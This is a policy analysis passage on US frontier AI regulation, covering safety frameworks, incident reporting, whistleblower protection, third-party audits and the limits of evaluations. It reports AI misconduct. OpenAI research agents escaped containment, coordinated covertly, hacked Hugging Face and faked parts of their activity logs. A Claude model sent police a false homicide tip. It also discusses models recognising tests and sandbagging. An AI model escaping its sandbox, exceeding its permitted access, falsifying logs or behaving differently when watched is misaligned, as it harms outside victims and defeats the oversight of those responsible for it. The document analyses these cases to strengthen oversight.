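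Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that a company could admit to doing essentially nothing about catastrophic risk and still comply, and that it could drop any commitment by publishing an update. The law is still of some use, because a company that admits to doing nothing will have to explain itself to customers, employees and legislators, and the ban on misleading statements makes it harder to pretend otherwise. But avoiding embarrassment is a weak incentive for a company whose competitor is about to release a better model.

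Studies of the published documents support the critics. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted all the best practices found across the 12 frameworks would have scored 52 percent. Few companies had stated in numbers how much risk they would accept, or said at what point they would pause development.

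The *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that companies' average score for openness had fallen from 58 to about 40 out of 100 in a year. Part of the fall may reflect changes to the index, and the index also covers matters unrelated to catastrophe, such as training data. Both studies measure what companies disclosed before SB 53 took effect. Repeating the framework study on the 2026 documents would take little effort and would help show whether the law has improved the frameworks or only made them longer.

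### Minimum contents set by a regulator

Section 3 of the FRONTIER Act responds to this problem by requiring the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements and review them at least yearly. The requirements are due after 180 days and the first frameworks after a year, so large developers would have about six months to work from the final rules. A company could still choose its own methods, but if the rules demanded specific thresholds and responses, a vague framework would not satisfy the law.

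Section 4(a) of the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives needs three additions. It lists what a framework must contain, but does not itself require a framework to meet the Under Secretary's rules. The sponsors' summary describes this as a requirement, so the section should state it. The list also lacks SB 53's separate item on applying safeguards, although two later items refer to "such mitigation". Another missing item is SB 53's requirement on managing risks from internal use, including the risk that models get around oversight. The Under Secretary could probably add both items by regulation, but Congress should include them in the bill to make sure they are required.

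The office also needs more attention. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, notes that the bill establishes the Under Secretary's position in a single line of its definitions. An official with a small staff and a 180-day deadline might copy the least demanding framework already in use.

Ball has argued that SB 53 prescribes little and that this is arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for officials to define the best practices. He now works at OpenAI, but the argument has force regardless. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly points out that OpenAI's own blueprint for regulation calls for comparable transparency reports, even though the methods needed to compare models do not yet exist. If a law required every company to use the same test for loss of control today, it would probably mandate a bad test.

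How much detail to require is therefore a difficult choice. Singer and colleagues list it among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. Their "trust but verify" approach works only if a framework is specific enough to check. This suggests that the rules should require enough detail for an informed outsider with the framework and the company's records to tell whether the company followed the framework.

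To pass this test, a framework would have to specify who decides whether to release a model, what evidence they need, and what the company will do when a model crosses a threshold. The company could choose its own evaluation, as long as it names the evaluation before it knows the result. It could also make exceptions, but would have to record each one and explain it to the regulator. Independent auditors would then have specific commitments and records to examine.

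Consumer protection law offers another way to enforce disclosure. In September, a bipartisan group of four senators announced a bill under which the Federal Trade Commission would enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*. The commission has relevant experience because it already pursues companies that break their published privacy promises. But that experience is mostly in checking whether companies kept their promises, which would not by itself make the promises stronger.

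### Whether the Constitution allows it

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts generally allow laws that require businesses to disclose plain facts about their products, such as ingredients. They are more suspicious of laws that require a company to state an opinion on a disputed subject.

Two court decisions from 2024 worry supporters of AI disclosure. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled categories of content such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court blocked a requirement that companies assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content. A developer could compare that assessment to a report on catastrophic risk, since both require a company to predict harm in writing.

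The comparison is imperfect because both blocked laws required companies to judge lawful speech that the state disliked, whereas frontier laws mostly require disclosures about weapons, computer intrusions and the security of a product. Test results and descriptions of safeguards are also closer to ordinary facts than a view on what counts as hate speech. The distinction is weakest for harmful manipulation, which can include political persuasion, and a US law that copied this category from the EU Code would invite a legal challenge.

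Drafters can reduce the risk by asking for facts where possible: which tests the company ran, what the results were, what it did in response, and who approved the release. Requiring companies to send material confidentially to a regulator may also be easier to defend than requiring them to publish it, though *NetChoice* shows that confidentiality is not always enough, because the assessments in that case went to the state rather than the public.

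## Reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers

Safety frameworks and transparency reports describe what a developer expects to happen. When something unexpected happens, the developer is often the first to know, and it may prefer to keep quiet to avoid lawsuits and embarrassment. Incident-reporting laws require it to tell the government. Whistleblower laws protect employees who speak up if the developer fails to report.

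### What a reporting law has to settle

A reporting law has to specify which events count, how soon the developer must report them, who receives the report, who else may read it, and what the recipient must do next. Choosing the events is the hardest part. Officials will learn little that isn't already public if the law covers only disasters, but they will get more reports than they can read if it covers every odd thing a model does in testing.

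California's SB 53 and the federal FRONTIER Act settle the other points as follows.

| | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it occurred |
| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police | 24 hours, to a law enforcement agency |
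| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | Under Secretary of Commerce, and state attorneys general who opt in |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests | Confidential, with access only for staff who need to know |
| Yearly summary, without names | To the legislature and governor from January 2027 | To Congress and the President from January 2028 |

New York's law will allow 72 hours when it takes effect in January. A short deadline is reasonable if the first report can be brief. California's statute, as reproduced by AGORA, requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer may amend its report when it learns more, but it doesn't have to. A company could send two sentences on the fifteenth day, find the cause a month later, and not disclose it.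 The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary require more detail by regulation.

Cal OES must review each developer's report and may share it with other parts of government, but the law does not require the office to investigate or to warn anyone. That is a serious gap if a model has found a flaw in widely used software, because other users would need a warning sooner than the yearly summary. The summaries also may not be very informative, because there are so few frontier developers that a detailed account would identify the company even without its name.

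SB 53 has a sensible way to avoid duplicate reports. If federal reporting rules are at least as strict as California's, Cal OES can let developers comply by following the federal ones. Congress could therefore create a single national reporting system without overriding state law.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In May 2026, OpenAI was training research models that it did not plan to release. It tried to keep the agents (copies of a model, each working on its own task) away from the internet and from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got around both restrictions. On May 12, an agent left the first note for others. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not understand how significant this was. They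 had the affected system repaired, and the company resumed its tests.

One of those tests measured how well models could hack. Some of its tasks may have been impossible, and agents that got stuck began looking for the answers elsewhere. On July 11 they broke into Hugging Face. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents had found the shared message board by then or soon after, and 700 joined the attack. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports more than 17,000 automated actions in a matter of hours. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI (2026) later updated its first announcement to say that the agents had also used accounts on four other services.

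Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it, and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19. The company connected the alert to the intrusion the next day and announced the connection on July 21.

OpenAI later published a technical report and let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, conduct their own investigation. But the groups could examine only 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, and agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. The public therefore has only the company's account of what its staff knew in May. Sen. Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions with an October 1 deadline, as IAPP reported. If a reporting law included the power to demand follow-up answers, getting them would not depend on a senator's letter or the company's goodwill.

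### Why California's law did not apply

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident in four clauses. The first covers unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, when this results in death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so this clause would not apply even if the agents had copied a frontier model.

The second clause covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The attack was a kind of event included in the definition of catastrophic risk, since it was a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and the models had evaded their developer's control. But nobody has reported harm anywhere near the definition's thresholds for casualties and property damage.

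The third clause covers loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. The injury requirement matters most here, because OpenAI had lost control of its agents in any ordinary sense. If the agents had broken into a hospital and disrupted a patient's treatment, the company might have had to report it. It would not have had to report the same break-in if no one had been harmed, although officials could have learned just as much from it.

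The fourth clause is the only one that does not require harm. It applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examined these elements shortly after the disclosure and found all of them uncertain.

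In July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, so it was unclear whether they had deceived the company. METR's investigation has since found that they faked parts of their activity logs, which makes deception much easier to show. The law's exception for evaluations probably doesn't help OpenAI, although KQED reported that the law expressly excludes this kind of test. The exception covers only tests designed to elicit deception, and this one was designed to measure hacking.

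Increased catastrophic risk is the hardest element to prove. Arnold and Llerena point out that almost any improvement in a model's abilities makes its actions more consequential, and that the damage here fell far short of mass casualties. But OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and the attack showed that OpenAI's controls had failed against models capable of breaking into a real company. A regulator could reasonably treat that as evidence of increased risk.

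Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold". He was right about the clauses that require harm, but his conclusion is more doubtful for the clause on deception. He testified 16 days before METR published its findings. New York and Illinois copied California's definition, so the same doubt applies there.

### The same facts under the FRONTIER Act

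The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives removes the injury requirement from the clauses on model weights and loss of control. OpenAI would therefore have had to report the incident within 72 hours, or by July 23 if that period began when it made the connection to Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on July 21, so the bill would have changed little at that stage.

It could have made more of a difference in May. If unauthorized internet access counts as loss of control, and if the company is responsible for what the internal team knew, OpenAI would have owed the government a report around the end of the month, six weeks before the attack. The government might have done nothing with the report, but someone senior at OpenAI would probably have had to read it before it went out.

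The bill does not define "loss of control" or specify whose knowledge starts the reporting period, so neither condition is certain. A very broad definition would cover an agent that looks up an answer on a website it was told to avoid, which must happen constantly. It would be better to require a prompt report when a model gets past a technical barrier meant to contain it or enters someone else's system without permission, and to leave lesser violations for a quarterly summary. The reporting period should start when any employee responsible for safety or security learns the facts.

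The bill also defines a foundation model as one "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". A developer might argue that this excludes a research prototype it never sells. The reporting form includes a question about whether an incident involved internal use, so the sponsors evidently mean to include such models, but they should say so in the definition.

### Proposals since the attack

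OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and lobbied against SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*), so its request in August 2026 to strengthen SB 53 was a reversal. According to The Next Web, OpenAI wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development and wanted developers to monitor unreleased models for conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. This wording fits the attack on Hugging Face but not the warning signs in May, when the agents were still mostly misusing OpenAI's own systems.

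Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he also thought the safeguards might be necessary. His worry would be justified if the state imposed the same monitoring on every start-up, but less so if the rule covered only developers that SB 53 already classifies as large. OpenAI may well benefit from the rule, and from appearing responsible after an embarrassing summer, but that doesn't make the rule a bad one.

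Rep. Suhas Subramanyam wants to add explicit containment requirements to the FRONTIER Act, according to Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. With these requirements, the government could act on a containment failure before a model had attacked anyone. The AI Kill Switch Act mainly concerns shutdown powers, but it would also require companies to report incidents, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

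Arnold and Llerena would instead have developers report events likely to change what the government or the public believes about the risks, such as unexpected behavior, advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and security failures. This would cover the attack and probably the activity in May. "Unexpected" is vague, and a developer could claim that nothing surprised it, so a regulator would need power to issue more precise rules and revise them. To limit the burden, Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice at first and a fuller report once the company has dealt with the problem.

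### Anthropic and the false police tip

Victims often can't report these incidents because they don't know about them. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had hacked three companies, two of which had not noticed, according to *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026).

On October 9 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes further unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In one case, the company had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On July 18 the model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders (Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, 2026).

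Anthropic took more than two months to find out that its AI had sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip (Mitchell, *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026). It notified the police on October 7, 81 days after the tip (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). The police called the delay unacceptable. The tip does not seem to have diverted any detectives, but a false tip that named a real person could have done much more damage.

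SB 53 would not require a report, because nobody was injured. Haiku 4.5 is also one of Anthropic's smaller models and may not be a frontier model, in which case the state only encourages reporting. OpenAI's proposed wording wouldn't cover the tip either, because the model used a public form and bypassed nothing. Under the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic could argue that it never lost control, since the model was roughly following the instructions in a badly designed test.

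A false tip that ends up in a spam folder probably doesn't need an urgent federal report, but the police should have heard about it promptly. California already requires companies to notify people whose personal data has been stolen. A similar rule could require developers to tell anyone whose systems their models have entered or anyone their models have misled, regardless of the damage. Such a rule would also have helped Hugging Face.

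The case also shows a weakness in every reporting deadline that runs from discovery. A 72-hour limit would not count the two months before Anthropic noticed the tip, so a company that monitors its models poorly gets more time to report than one that monitors them well. This is the best argument for OpenAI's proposed monitoring duty. A law could also count the 72 hours from when a company with reasonable monitoring would have discovered the incident.

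### Lessons from aviation

A developer that searches hard for incidents will find more of them and look worse than its rivals. Aviation had a similar problem. In December 1974, a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's crews.

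The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting pilots to report near misses, but many did not trust the agency that could suspend their licenses. Since 1976, NASA has collected the reports instead. It has no power to punish pilots, and it removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. The FAA also generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it to NASA within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. Pilots, controllers and others now send roughly 100,000 reports a year, largely because a report protects the person who files it.

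Parts of this system would carry over to AI. An agency without the power to fine developers could receive the reports, remove trade secrets, and warn other companies within days. Developers use similar training methods, so a way of cheating on tests that appears in one company's model will often appear in another's. The law could also bar regulators from using a voluntary report as evidence against the company that sent it, while still letting them investigate the event by other means.

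Anonymity would be harder to achieve for AI companies than for pilots, because thousands of pilots might have made a given mistake, but only a few companies could have lost control of 1,200 agents at once. Immunity from one regulator can help a pilot who wants to keep a license, but it would not help an AI company worried about lawsuits, investors and competitors. Immunity might also protect a company that had been careless, so it should not extend to incidents that injure outsiders or that the company deliberately ignored.

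Aviation uses both mandatory and voluntary reports. Airlines must report accidents, and an independent board investigates them. A similar division would suit AI, with mandatory reports when a model escapes containment or enters someone else's systems, and voluntary, protected reports for smaller failures. Engineers should be able to use the voluntary system without their employer's permission. People at OpenAI had noticed the problem in May, and an outside channel would have given them somewhere else to report it.

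### Whom whistleblower law protects

SB 53 protects a "covered employee", which it defines as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This includes safety researchers but may not include an engineer who maintains the servers and notices something alarming in the logs. It also excludes contractors, whom legislators removed from the bill before passing it, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Companies often hire contractors to test models for dangerous behavior, so the law leaves out some of the people most likely to see it.

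A covered employee may disclose information to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe, even if mistakenly, that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

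The remedies are fairly strong. An employee who sues over retaliation has to show that the disclosure contributed to it, and the company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing without the disclosure. Courts can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and to pay a winning employee's legal fees. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, update the person who reported a concern every month, and inform officers and directors every quarter, except any whom the employee has accused.

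Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations of the law. It is less useful when a company does something dangerous but legal. Suppose a server engineer at OpenAI had tried to warn the state in late May about escaped agents that had injured nobody. SB 53 might not have covered the engineer. The general law might not have helped either, because the escape was not clearly a reportable incident, so the company's silence about it was not clearly a violation. The narrow definition of an incident therefore also weakens the protection for whistleblowers.

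Even a safety researcher would have had some doubt about being protected, because the danger must come from a catastrophic risk, and it is hard to be confident that agents cheating on a test could cause that much harm. A better law would protect anyone who works for a developer, including contractors and former employees, and anyone who reasonably reports a serious failure of safety or security.

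### What confidentiality agreements can still block

In May 2024, Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees had to promise never to criticize the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI abandoned the practice after the report. SB 53 now bars developers from using contracts or policies to prevent covered employees from making protected disclosures, so a developer could not use such a promise to stop a safety researcher from going to the attorney general.

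It could still stop the researcher from going to a journalist, an outside scientist or the public. It might also prevent a direct warning to Hugging Face, because the law doesn't list victims among the people an employee may tell. Cal OES is also missing from the list, although developers must send their incident reports there. The general whistleblower law probably covers a report to Cal OES about a violation, but an employee worried about a danger that breaks no law would be safer going to the attorney general. Legislators should add Cal OES and the affected company to the list.

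Some limits on disclosure are worth keeping, because publishing evidence of a dangerous ability may also show attackers how to use it, and companies are entitled to protect unrelated trade secrets. European law deals with this by treating publication as a last resort. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered violations of the AI Act. It protects contractors and former workers as well as employees, and allows them to go public if the authorities do not respond in time or if the public is in imminent danger.

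Federal protection is weaker. The summary of the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists no whistleblower section. The bill could also indirectly weaken California's protections. If it displaced SB 53's disclosure and reporting duties, employees would have fewer state violations to report. Sen. Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect contractors and former employees nationwide and prevent companies from making them sign away their rights. Its sponsors could add it to the FRONTIER Act without changing the rest of the bill.

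## Having outsiders check what developers say

Incident reports and whistleblowers reveal problems that someone inside the company has already noticed. Outside checkers can look for problems that nobody inside has noticed, but only if they have enough access. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine only part of what led to the Hugging Face attack, and no law entitled them to more. In a September letter to the Senate, ARI (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups asked for mandatory, independent audits. They argued that voluntary commitments go only as far as companies allow.

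### Private verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives requires every large developer to hire a third party each year to audit whether it followed its own safety framework. Because that audit would not show whether the framework itself is adequate, very large developers must also retain an independent verifier, a private organization with a federal license, to judge the framework and safeguards. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, puts the number of very large developers at roughly five.

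To become a licensed verifier, an organization submits its proposed tests and methods to the Under Secretary of Commerce, who must find that they are adequate and that the organization is independent of the AI industry. The developer then chooses a licensed verifier and pays it. On request, the verifier gets unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The developer may impose narrow security rules, but the verifier's report must describe any significant limits on what it could see. The assessment also covers models that the developer uses only internally.

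At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do about any problems, and the verifier has another seven to comment on the answer. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. If the verifier decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, so that the Secretary can consider an emergency order.

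Less urgent failures have weaker consequences. Section 5 requires a developer to describe its response to recommended fixes, but not to make them. A developer could reply that it will change nothing, and the verifier could do little more than record its disapproval. The Under Secretary's regulations must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", which might close this gap, but the phrase might apply to verifiers alone. Congress should require the developer to make each fix or persuade the Under Secretary that it is unnecessary.

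The starting date is another weakness. Existing developers must retain a verifier within a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one able to do the work. If no organization qualifies, the duty never begins. A fixed date would be safer, with government evaluators doing the work until a private verifier is ready.

### Government evaluators inside the company

According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. The government would choose them, so a company could not replace one who found problems. An evaluator who works alongside the engineers can see a model during training and watch how the company uses it before release. If an evaluator found problems, the regulator could use the civil penalties and emergency authority that the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs says the bill would provide.

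California may be the first to require outside evaluation. On December 7, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would amend SB 53. The state would assign evaluators to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development (*ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, 2026). Developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally and before releasing it. Cal OES could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or make a company disclose information about one.

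Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, strongly endorses AB 1 but expects its authors to fix some technical problems. He reports that the bill would lower the compute threshold to 10^25 operations and that the state's attorney general is formally co-sponsoring it. AB 1's strongest duties would reach the invented laboratory with almost no revenue and the invented small-model firm, both of which SB 53 treats lightly or misses, because of the lower threshold and a test based on spending instead of revenue.

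Embedded evaluators may become too friendly with the people they check, or start hoping for a job at the company that pays several times as much. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant, normally moves them to a different site within seven years. AI evaluators should probably move much sooner, and wait a year or two before working for a company they have evaluated.

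Evaluators who are independent of the industry may also face pressure from politicians. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the administration had asked staff at CAISI, the federal testing center, to report informally to a White House office. Third Way's *Check before launch* warns that politicized decisions could let more dangerous models onto the market. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, a company might reasonably wonder whether an unfavorable evaluation reflected its model or its politics. Evaluators could protect themselves by sending their findings to Congress and the administration at the same time.

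### Auditors under the White House deadline

The fastest arrangement is also the least strict. In a voluntary accord, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Each company can choose and pay its own auditor and negotiate what the auditor may see, including whether it looks at internal models. The accord sets no deadline for finishing an audit.

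A bad finding would have no automatic legal consequence. Each company aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance by January 31, but an auditor hired in late December will have had little time to find much. Still, the companies can start now, whereas the first assessments under the FRONTIER Act might not begin until mid-2028 even if Congress passed it this month. The government would have six months to write the licensing rules, and developers would have up to a year after the first license to hire a verifier. The voluntary audits could be useful in the meantime if companies published their auditors' terms of access.

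| | FRONTIER Act verifiers | Embedded government evaluators | White House commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Developer, from a licensed list | Government | Developer |
| Who pays | Developer | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | Developer |
| Access | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Daily work inside the company | Whatever the contract allows |
| Internal use | Covered | Covered | Up to the company |
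| After a bad finding | Report to the regulator; referral within 72 hours if the risk is imminent | Regulator can act directly | Board review |

### When the audited company pays

A verifier that depends on a developer for its income has a reason to be lenient, and FRONTIER verifiers would have only about five possible customers. A verifier that lost one after a harsh report might lose a fifth of its potential business, and the other four would know that the report was the reason. Financial auditors have had the same problem, even though they have many more clients. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services, and it approved accounts that hid huge debts.

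For the annual audit, the FRONTIER Act prohibits financial interests between the developer and the auditor, as well as payment that depends on the result. It doesn't repeat these rules for licensed verifiers, although their judgments matter more. The Under Secretary would have to address this through regulations on conflicts of interest and sources of funding. Even if result-based payment were banned, a verifier hoping for a renewed contract would still have a reason to favor the developer.

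The bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, except when willful misconduct causes death or serious injury. Without this protection, few organizations would take the work, since one lawsuit could bankrupt a small one. But it means that the main threat to a careless verifier is losing its license. The Under Secretary must revoke the license if models that the verifier approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. This exception gives verifiers a good reason to document the problems they find. The bill also requires the Government Accountability Office to report to Congress every year on whether verifiers are independent enough.

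The most promising remedy is for the regulator to assign the verifier and pay it from pooled industry fees. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues tested a similar idea in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. In the experiment, auditors worked at randomly assigned factories for a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. False reports of compliance fell sharply, and the factories polluted less.

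Pollution is much easier to measure than catastrophic risk, so a second team would find it harder to prove an AI verifier wrong. But the financial incentive is the same, and the FRONTIER Act would need only modest changes to copy the experiment. The bill already lets the Under Secretary charge large developers a registration fee and order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" an earlier one. It could extend the fee to cover assessments and require a different verifier to repeat some of them.

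Bauer-Kahan's summary of AB 1 leaves out who would pay the embedded evaluators, and the bill's merits and cost can't be fully judged without knowing that. If developers pay the state and the state pays the evaluators, that would avoid most of the conflict of interest. Johnson (2026) reports in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, but that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

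### Whether a model's benefits outweigh its risk

A verifier also needs a standard to judge against. The FRONTIER Act's standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means safeguards must be good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier must consider how likely the benefits and harms are and how large they would be.

Suppose a model will bring benefits worth $50 billion in a year, but has a 1 percent chance of contributing to an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. US agencies often value preventing one death at around $13 million. The expected loss is then 0.01 × 100,000 × $13 million, or $13 billion, which is less than the benefits, so the model passes. If the chance of an epidemic is 10 percent, the expected loss is $130 billion and the model fails. A verifier couldn't reliably determine which probability is right with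 any existing test. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that there is no agreed method for evaluating loss of control.

The standard would be hard to defend even with perfect estimates. It permits more danger the more useful a model is. Suppose a $100 million safeguard could halve the 1 percent risk. It would prevent an expected loss of $6.5 billion, but the developer wouldn't have to install it, because the model passes without it. The developer and its customers would also receive most of the benefits, while many of the people at risk might never use the model.

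Benefits deserve some weight, because a limit that ignored them would treat a model that speeds up vaccine research the same as one that writes advertisements. A better rule would set a maximum risk that no benefit could justify exceeding. Below that maximum, it would require any safeguard whose burden is smaller than the harm it is likely to prevent. Verifiers would still need rough probabilities, but they could often compare two safeguards without estimating a model's total value to society.

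### What a clean test result proves

A model that refuses all 300 of an evaluator's requests for help with a dangerous task might still comply once in every few hundred attempts. The evaluator can use statistics to work out how high that rate could plausibly be.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent, and at any higher rate the chance is even lower. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 for a large number of trials gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 trials, the bound is about 1 percent.

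Suppose people use the model a million times a day. A failure rate of 1 percent would mean 10,000 failures a day. An evaluator would need 3 million trials without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that the model fails no more than once a day on average. Showing that it fails no more than once a year would take about 1.1 billion.

The bound is the highest failure rate that fits the evidence, so the true rate could be far lower. Most users never ask for anything dangerous. If one request in 10,000 were dangerous, a million daily requests would include 100 dangerous ones, and a 1 percent failure rate would mean one failure a day. Most of these failures would not cause a catastrophe. But attackers look for the prompts most likely to work, so their success rate may be much higher than the rate in an evaluator's sample.

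Aircraft regulators face the same problem because they want catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, and no manufacturer could fly that many test hours. Engineers instead calculate the risk from what they know about each part and its backups. Nobody understands neural networks well enough to calculate a frontier model's risk this way.

Tests are much better at showing that a danger exists than that it doesn't. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's Zero Energy network in all 12 completed runs, which was enough to show that it could. A law can therefore rely more on a failed safety test than on a passed one. A good rule would treat serious failures as a reason to stop, and clean results as only one part of the case for release.

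### Models that suspect a test

The 3/*n* rule assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it may be in a test, undermines this assumption. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI reported that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

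If the same share applied to the 300 clean trials, only 12 would be free of suspicion, and 12 clean trials leave an upper bound of about 22 percent instead of 1 percent. This count is pessimistic, because a model may suspect it is being tested and still behave exactly as it otherwise would. It may also have the same suspicion during ordinary work, in which case tests and real use would be more alike than the 96 percent suggests. Evaluators should compare how often the model suspects a test in each setting before deciding how much to discount a result.

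Tests of ability are harder to cheat on than tests of behavior. A model that cannot break into a network cannot pass a test that requires it to, though a model that can could hide its ability by deliberately doing badly. To pass an alignment test, a model may only need to behave well when it detects signs that it is being tested.

If a law makes release depend on evaluations, this means a developer could test its model honestly, pass, and still release something dangerous. The developer could then show a court its clean results, and a regulator might have no evidence that the model was unsafe until someone got hurt. A developer could also train the model to stop mentioning its suspicions, which would improve the figures without necessarily changing what the model does.

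The law should therefore require developers to report, along with each test result, how often the model seemed to suspect it was being tested. It should also require evidence that doesn't depend on fooling the model, such as logs of its behavior during real work inside the company, and limits on which systems it can reach, regardless of its intentions. Embedded evaluators can watch a model do real work for months, which is one of the best arguments for using them. A verifier that visits twice a year relies more on tests, although the FRONTIER Act helps by requiring a new report within seven days if later evidence overturns a favorable finding.

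### Whether government has the staff

The main objection to government evaluators is that there are too few of them and the companies can pay them much more. For example, an agency with $15 million a year for the work could employ 30 evaluators at $500,000 each, including overhead, and would have nothing left for computing. The Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) also argues that private verifiers are inherently more agile than a federal regulator.

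Government checks on AI models are weaker when the agency doing them has too few staff. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that under OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation, a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline for evaluating it. An understaffed agency would then have to rush its work or allow the model's release unchecked.

But a government would need to check only the five or so largest developers, not thousands of companies. Placing 15 evaluators at each would cost about $37.5 million a year, assuming $500,000 per evaluator. Over three years, that is roughly 0.2 percent of what five companies together must have spent on AI to reach the FRONTIER Act's top tier. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have given CAISI $100 million a year, according to the research group LawAI. Computing for the tests would cost extra, but the law could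 require developers to provide it.

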